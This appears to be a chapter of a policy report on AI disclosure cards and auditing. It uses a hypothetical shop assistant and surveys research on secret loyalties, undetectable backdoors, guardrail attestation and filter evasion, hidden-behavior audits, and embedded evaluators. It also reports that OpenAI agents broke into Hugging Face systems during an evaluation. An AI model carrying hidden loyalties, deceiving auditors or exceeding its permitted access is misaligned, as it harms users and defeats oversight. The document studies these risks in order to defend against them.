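A more serious version is a *secret loyalty*, in which a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organization while otherwise behaving normally. Chan points out that a developer is unlikely to disclose such a loyalty in its model spec, so a model could follow the whole published spec and still have one. The same applies to a disclosure card. The company that signs the card may not know about the loyalty, since a supplier or a single employee could have planted it.

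In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied models with a deliberately planted loyalty. Black-box audits found nothing unless the auditors already knew whom the model favored, and little even then. A check of the training data did flag planted examples.

A standard list of topics that every shop must address would help with the kettle deal only if the list included recommendations.

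### Conditions no test includes

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can make it misbehave on certain inputs that no practical amount of outside testing will find. It also proves that, for some training methods, even a person with the weights and the training data can't detect the backdoor.

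The result shows that this is possible, but it isn't evidence that any company has done it. It also doesn't cover every way of planting such a condition. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that when the condition enters a model only through the labels on its training examples, an investigator with the weights and enough labeled examples can reconstruct it. Getting enough examples may be the hard part, because the investigator needs some inputs that trigger the bad behavior.

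A hidden condition wouldn't make the shop's value limit false, because the entry makes no claim about conversations unlike those in the test.

### Promises that are kept but do no good

An assistant that refused every refund would never break the shop's $500 rule. The rule protects the shop against fraud and expensive mistakes, but it doesn't help a customer who is owed a refund on an $80 kettle.

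Mnemom warns users of its Alignment Cards that "Verified does NOT equal safe." An agent's record can match the values on its card even if those values are bad. The company's software can also compare two agents' cards before the agents work together. Two sales agents that both declare "maximize revenue" might pass that comparison easily, but this wouldn't show that they treat customers well.

Readers can at least look for this problem by asking how badly an assistant could behave without breaking the commitment printed on the card. If it could behave very badly, the card needs a second commitment that limits the bad behavior the first one allows. For instance, the shop could promise to pay at least 95% of valid claims under $500 within three days.

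### Safeguards that run but don't work

Many companies give their AI agents a *guardrail*, a filter that checks an agent's messages or actions and blocks unsafe ones. Customers usually can't tell whether the filter is on. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for proving that it is.

The developer loads an open-source filter into a trusted execution environment and then adds its own agent, whose instructions can stay private. Everything sent between the agent and the user goes through the filter. For each reply, the hardware can then sign an attestation that contains a hash of the filter's code and a hash of the message and reply. A user who has the public code can check both.

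Jin and her co-authors tried altering the filter's code, the attestation and the reply, and the check detected every attempt. The sealed version took about a third longer to respond than an ordinary one.

The filters themselves did much worse. One of the two tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in a standard test set, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. At that rate, 46 out of 100 unsafe messages would get through, and each could come with a valid proof that the filter had run. The other filter, which checks factual claims by searching the web, caught 81% of the false claims but also rejected 39% of the true ones.

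Because the filter's code is public, a dishonest developer can work out in advance how to get misleading replies past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a genuine proof alongside false advice. They write that nobody should interpret or advertise the proof as a proof of safety, and they suggest that users insist on filters that researchers have tested and broadly accept.

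A disclosure card should list the filter's error rates next to the proof. Otherwise, readers could be reassured that a filter checks every reply without learning that it misses almost half of the unsafe ones.

### What each entry establishes

The table sorts the entries on the shop's card by what a reader learns if they are true.

| Entry | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
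| Digital signature | Authorship and integrity: the holder of the shop's key approved this text, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the text is worth relying on |
| Version number and hashes | Which files the shop tested | Whether those files make a good assistant |
| No refund above $500 without an approval | A bound on behavior | Whether customers get the refunds they are owed |
| Known defects named in 200 of 200 conversations at 10 turns, 191 at 30 and 162 at 60 | A test result | Other kinds of pressure, and defects that the shop never recorded |
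| Invented returns policy: 27 cases in 300 questions before the repair, none after | A test result and a piece of history | Faults that the shop hasn't found or listed |

None of these entries establishes whose interests the shop built the assistant to serve. The shop could state "We designed this assistant to put customers first", but no transcript could refute it. Narrower commitments could give better evidence, such as publishing how often the assistant recommends each brand and which brands pay the shop. If the paying brand got 70% of the recommendations but only 20% of the sales made without the assistant, customers could judge whether the assistant favors that brand.

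### The argument against waiting for an open box

If the developer published its weights and training data, experts could look directly for hidden loyalties and conditions, which might close these gaps.

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue against a related demand that experts be able to explain how an AI system works inside before anyone uses it in a sensitive field such as medicine or credit. They accept that internal evidence is useful, but consider it a fallacy to make it the deciding condition. Publishing a system's weights doesn't explain how it works, so if even a good explanation isn't enough to justify using the system, openness alone isn't either.

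The argument has four premises:

1. **AI ability is uneven across similar tasks.** In a field experiment, AI helped consultants on many tasks, but on one complex managerial task it made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Permission should therefore apply to a particular use of a model, not to the model in general.
2. **Societies already authorize experts whose thinking they can't inspect.** A surgeon needs training, exams and supervised practice, and can be sued or lose her license. Nobody asks for a theory of how her brain reaches decisions.
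3. **Understanding a model doesn't mean being able to correct it.** The evidence is a medical experiment with a gap of 53 percentage points between the hazards a model represented internally and those it acted on.
4. **Follow-up after release is often missing.** In a review of 692 AI medical devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), only 9.0% of the public documents contained a prospective study for monitoring the device on the market.

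Konrad and his co-authors conclude that permission should depend on whether a particular use is limited in scope, checkable, monitored, accountable, open to appeal and revocable.

The 53-point figure is weaker than it looks. It comes from Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Interpretability without actionability* tested the language model Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 short patient cases. Of these, 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction, and the model detected 65 of them (45.1%) in its answers. A probe, which is a simple classifier, was trained to recognize hazardous cases from the model's internal activity and scored 98.2%. The 53-point figure is the difference between the two percentages.

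But the two numbers measure different things. The 98.2% is the chance that the probe rates a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, while the 45.1% is the share of hazards detected. The software that read the model's answers also missed many valid warnings, such as advice to contact the patient's doctor. With a better version, the measured detection rate rose to 72.9%, and the gap shrank to about 25 points.

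The same experiment provides better evidence for the third premise. The team tried four ways of using internal information to correct the model. The most successful fixed 19 of the 79 missed hazards, or 24%, but undid 4 of the 65 correct detections. Another identified 3,695 internal features associated with hazards, but changing the top 20 had no effect on any answer.

Still, Basu and colleagues suggest that a probe could serve as a separate alarm that sends risky cases to a person. Building one requires access to the model's internals, so their results also give hospitals a reason to want that access.

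The 9.0% figure also needs care, because a manufacturer may run a follow-up study without describing it in the public document. On a related question, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices authorized by December 2025 to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival. The FDA does some monitoring that isn't public, so a lack of published evidence doesn't prove that the devices aren't monitored.

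These numbers support the call for better monitoring, but they also weaken the comparison with surgeons. That comparison works if institutions check opaque experts and act on what they find. For AI medical devices, it's often hard to tell from the public record whether anyone has done this.

### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues turn their conclusion into a measure called Verification Coverage, which they want published next to a model's ability scores. It has six components, each of which counts as 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 otherwise. Here is how the shop's card might do:

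| Component | Question | The shop's card |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the actual use falls within the approved use? | 0: the card doesn't give the share |
| Verifier strength | Can somebody check the outputs? | 1: an auditor can compare them with payment records and the defect list |
| Monitoring maturity | Would somebody notice failures or changes after release? | 0, unless the shop regularly grades real conversations |
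| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? | 1: the shop signed the card |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | 0: the card gives no way to appeal |
| Revocation readiness | Did the company decide in advance what would make it withdraw the system? | 0: the card lists no such trigger |

The overall result is the lowest of the six values, not their average:

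VC = min(*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*₆)

The shop gets min(0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) = 0. Taking the minimum means a single zero is enough to withhold permission, whereas an average would let a company make up for having no appeals process by testing more. A pass only allows the responsible institution to consider the system, and doesn't oblige anyone to approve it.

Konrad and his co-authors have high-stakes uses in mind, and all six components would be a lot to ask of a kettle shop. But the missing components suggest useful additions to a card. For example, the shop could commit, as a separate invariant, to switching the assistant off within 24 hours of any confirmed breach of the refund rule.

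The minimum rule may be too strict to apply as written. Konrad and his co-authors rate existing oversight in five areas (medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice) as high, medium or low on each component. Every area has at least one "low", so if a "low" counted as zero, the rule would withhold permission in all five. They present the ratings as a way to decide what to repair first, which seems more practical.

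Like the disclosure card, Verification Coverage can miss a secret loyalty, since a system with one could score 1 on all six components. Konrad and his co-authors partly concede this. They accept that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and that such evidence is necessary where nothing else is reliable.

### What access can find

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case for giving auditors access to a model's weights. Testers who can only send messages to a system and read its replies have to guess which inputs might cause failures, because there are far too many to try. Auditors with the weights can calculate which changes to an input make failure more likely. They can also briefly retrain a copy to see whether a harmful ability that the developer had trained away comes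 back.

Access to a model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please liberal or conservative users. Without internal access, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the chatbot didn't do this. But if no classifier can predict a user's politics from the model's internal activity, the model is much less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

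Training data and development records can reveal further problems. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and abusive material that earlier users had overlooked. With the shop's kettle deal, an auditor might need thousands of conversations to notice that the assistant slightly favors one brand. With the training data, the auditor could search for the brand's name and might find the examples that taught the assistant to recommend it.

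Results from 2026 complicate this case, at least for weights. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, including secret loyalties, and not to confess when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model.

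Tools that used a model's internals helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best outside tools. One of them, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Part of the problem was the investigator, a fairly small AI model that sometimes ignored useful evidence or couldn't separate it from noise. A skilled person might get more out of the same tools. The investigator also didn't have the training data, where Lamerton and Roger had found the clearest signs of a planted loyalty.

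*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position. It treats outside testing as the minimum for any audit because such tests show how the system behaves, whatever its internals look like. This fits the *AuditBench* results fairly well. Auditors should test the assistant as customers use it even when they have the weights, and they can still find a lot without them.

Some of the gaps would remain even if a developer published everything. For certain training methods, the 2022 proof rules out detecting a hidden condition even with the weights and the training data. The filters in Jin and her co-authors' system are already public, which lets a dishonest developer prepare replies that get past them. The $500 rule does little for a customer with a faulty kettle, which is clear without access to the weights.

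Giving auditors access helps most with traits that the company left off the card, and it doesn't require publication. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors work under confidentiality agreements, either through restricted connections to the developer's servers or in secure rooms on its premises. They also want audit reports to disclose what access the auditors had. "No hidden loyalty found" on a card would be weak evidence if the auditor could only chat with the assistant, but considerably stronger if the auditor had searched its training data.

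## Who checks a card and what a false one costs

Customers, outside researchers, auditors and regulators could all check parts of the shop's card. A customer sees only their own conversations. A researcher with ordinary access can run thousands of conversations, but sees no more of the system than a customer does. An auditor with inside access can read the shop's files under a confidentiality agreement. A regulator with the right legal powers can demand those files even if the shop objects.

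Anyone can verify the signature. The other entries are harder:

| Entry | Customer | Outside researcher | Auditor with inside access | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund above $500 without an approval | Can report a large refund, but can't see whether anyone approved it | Can try to talk the assistant into one | Can compare every refund with the approvals | Can demand the same records |
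| Names known defects at a given length of conversation | Can save a reply that denies a defect | Can run similar conversations, but can't see the defect list | Can rerun the shop's own test and look for unreported batches | Can order a new test |
| Correction record | Can notice that their own complaint is missing | Can test the current version, but not a withdrawn one | Can run the old version and search the complaints | Can compare the record with complaints it has received |
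| Hash of the deployed system | Can check an attestation, if the shop provides one | Can notice when answers to repeated questions change | Can recalculate the hash from the files | Can send an expert to do so |

Customers together see far more real use than anyone else, and any one of them can refute an invariant with a single signed transcript, so they are better checkers than they look. Regulators have the strongest powers but may lack the staff to run tests, so auditors would probably do much of the work.

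### Four levels of assurance

"Audited" can mean that someone spent three weeks sending prompts to a model or three years inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such cases. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
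| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, interviews across departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
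| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to weights and training data, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tests of the hardware itself | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

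The assurance level describes how confident the auditor is, not how well the company did. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

In January 2026, Brundage and his co-authors placed the best current practice at AAL-1. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

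For a disclosure card, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says, so a company that ran 14 batches of tests and reported only the best one would probably not be caught. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, checks that the audited model is the one in use, and asks staff how they make decisions. These checks would cover most of the claims on that company's card, though a determined fraud could still succeed.

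An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to expire automatically when those change. The shop could apply this to individual entries. New instructions for the assistant would cancel the auditor's approval of the value limit, but approval of the refund rule could stand if the payment software enforces that rule.

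Auditors need independence as well as access. Under the proposal, a lead auditor couldn't own shares in the company, and payment couldn't depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes for another contract next year still has a reason to be lenient, so the team also wants payment methods that don't make auditors directly dependent on the companies they check. Several co-authors work for organizations that assess AI companies, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and those organizations could benefit from greater demand for audits.

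### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By late 2026, some evaluators were working inside the companies. A major reason was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs. An evaluator who receives only the model can't check that.

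Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto publication of their conclusions.

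METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have let it use their models for free. METR still depends on those companies for access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise in which the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

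OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations:

| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
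| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training based on rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; a public report |

The terms differ between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI will see the report before publication and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete findings.

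Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the principles the company published in September. A delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a published test score was wrong, because customers keep relying on that score in the meantime.

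Critics doubt that these arrangements amount to what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

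Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the program and considers all four organizations good choices, but agrees that it falls short of the promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites The Information's report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

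How much these limits matter depends on the entry. To check a value limit, an assessor mainly needs the model, the test conversations and the grading, so a lack of Slack access does little harm. The limits matter more for a correction record, because the best evidence that a company left out a fault may be an old message in which an engineer complains about it, or a colleague who remembers the incident.

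Nobody has formally assigned these programs an assurance level. METR's position at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. Transluce's pilot is short enough for AAL-1, but its access to internal tests and safety documentation goes somewhat beyond that level.

### Redacted evidence

When a company redacts the evidence but not the conclusion, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgment. Anthropic did this with METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed. METR had the right to disclose that important evidence was missing, and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

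A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report in November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused in a December 4 letter on the grounds that the missing information is commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy of the evidence by December 11. Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. The evidence could still leak, and the committee would need experts to interpret the material.

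In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face incident, raises a more basic doubt about auditing. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She therefore wants outside investigators to spend less effort checking claims and more producing evidence, and to publish as much of that evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge the investigators' work, which would make it harder for companies to choose friendly investigators.

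Disclosure cards would address part of this criticism, since every entry has to be precise enough to refute. But developers can't report measurements that nobody knows how to make. For loss of control, the most accurate entry a developer could write today might be "no reliable test available", which would give an auditor nothing to certify.

### The record of voluntary promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing, the security of model weights and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, and the average was 54%.

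The researchers scored conduct that companies had disclosed publicly, so the result doesn't mean the companies broke 46% of their promises. A company that secured its weights well but never described how could still get a low score. Scores were lowest for security, and companies have good reasons not to publish details about it. But a promise that outsiders can't confirm is of limited use to them, even if the company keeps it.

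The scores are also out of date. The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index is more recent but measures disclosure in general. Altman's pledge is newer and shows how a vague term makes a promise hard to enforce. "Employee-like access" could have meant access to Slack, interviews with anyone, or just a desk and a laptop. If OpenAI had said in September which of these it would provide, there would be no need to argue about whether it had provided them in November.

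### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

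The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. For the most capable models, signatories send the EU's AI Office a model report. The report includes a specification of how the developer intends the model to behave: the principles it should follow, how it should prioritize conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse.

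Some of these duties resemble parts of a disclosure card, but regulators receive much of the information in confidence.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Closest part of a disclosure card |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: publish the framework and any material changes | The public, with redactions allowed | The commitment changes in a correction record |
| SB 53: publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | The public, with redactions allowed | The system's identity and a summary of some test results |
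| SB 53: report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | The system faults in a correction record |
| EU Code: submit a model report | The AI Office; the public gets a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | Test results, and the intended values behind them |
| EU Code: report serious incidents | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | The system faults in a correction record |

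A card could handle redactions the way SB 53 does. Under that law, a developer may remove trade secrets or security details from a published document, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as possible without revealing it. The developer must also keep the unredacted version for five years. If the card included a hash of that version, a regulator could check the stored file against it.

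The California law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer can also be liable for breaking its own framework, so a published commitment has legal force until the developer changes it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

That is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company in this group. European fines can be much larger. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The grounds include supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request.

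Neither system would help much with the entries on the shop's card. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The harm from an assistant that hides kettle defects is far below that threshold. Neither law requires developers to report how many turns a model stays honest under pressure, or to sign their disclosures digitally.

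Misleading wording can also be hard to punish when the underlying number is accurate, as with the estimate in Anthropic's August report whose presentation METR criticized. A prosecutor would probably find such a case much harder to win than one about an invented test result.

### Safety claims in court

General consumer protection law covers shops as well as frontier developers. In the United States, federal and state laws prohibit businesses from deceiving customers, and a false claim about what a product does can count as deception.

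Public statements about AI safety have already led to lawsuits. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

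A disclosure card would narrow such disputes. People can argue for years about whether a chatbot is "safe", but they can establish much faster whether the shop ran 200 conversations at 60 turns and whether the assistant named the defect in 162 of them.

The same precision could discourage companies from issuing cards. US courts often treat vague praise, such as "the best service in town", as sales talk that no reasonable customer relies on, but they give specific factual claims less protection. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the shop to replace its 81% result with a statement that it "cares deeply about honesty".

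Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by treating honest mistakes differently from lies, possibly using SB 53's good-faith exception as a model. A shop that published its method, kept the transcripts and promptly corrected a wrong figure might face no penalty, while one that invented the conversations would get no protection. Buyers could also write the card into their contracts, so that a hospital could cancel its purchase after a confirmed breach without proving intent to deceive.

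### Objections to requiring cards

Cost is a serious objection to making every small company publish a card and hire an auditor. Even the cheapest assurance level could cost $300,000, which would ruin most kettle shops. The card itself can cost much less. The shop tested its value limit with 20,000 messages, or about 2 million tokens at 100 tokens each. At the price Schnabl and colleagues give for running a small model on an ordinary GPU, that test would cost $2.40. A larger model might cost a hundred times as much, or $240.

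Staff time would cost more. Someone has to write the scenarios, check the grading and update the card, and a shop with five employees may have nobody who can. A supplier could spread the expense by running one set of tests for all its customers, so each shop would only have to test what it changed. Legal duties can also depend on size, as they do in California. For a small shop, a voluntary card with two well-chosen invariants would probably be more useful than a mandatory one with 20 entries copied from a template.

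**Compelled speech.** Andreessen Horowitz argues that some broad disclosure mandates would violate the US Constitution, and case law offers some support. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech.

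The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) that the government can require businesses to include purely factual and uncontroversial information in their advertising, if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A count of refunds paid without approval would probably fit that description fairly well. A duty to declare whether an assistant is politically fair would be much riskier, since people disagree about what fairness means. It is uncertain how courts would treat a value limit, because the number is a fact but choosing the value and test involves judgment.

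The constitutional problem is smaller if nobody has to publish a card. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems for high-stakes uses, and that insurers could add further pressure. A public hospital could also ask for a card when it buys a system. Companies that object could decline to bid, although a company whose main customer is the state might have little choice.

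A card can give false reassurance, because a buyer who sees a tidy table and a valid signature might assume that somebody has audited the system. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could also become a checkbox exercise. Advanced methods don't remove this risk, since even a double-blind evaluation can use poor questions. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

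The card can make the mistake less likely by stating who checked each entry and what they could see. Transluce plans to report which access it requested and what OpenAI declined. An auditor of the shop could do the same:

| Entry | Checked by | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rule | An outside auditor, November 2026 | All payment records and approvals for version 3.2 | No breach found |
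| Value limit for known defects | The shop only | Not applicable | No independent check |
| Correction record | An outside auditor, November 2026 | Customer complaints; the shop declined access to staff messages | Two missing faults found and added |

The refusal in the last row should count against the shop unless the shop has a good reason. Financial auditors can already qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, if a company withholds evidence they need. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If the shop refused because the messages contain customers' addresses, the auditor could offer to read the messages at the shop with the addresses removed, and record on the card whether the shop agreed.
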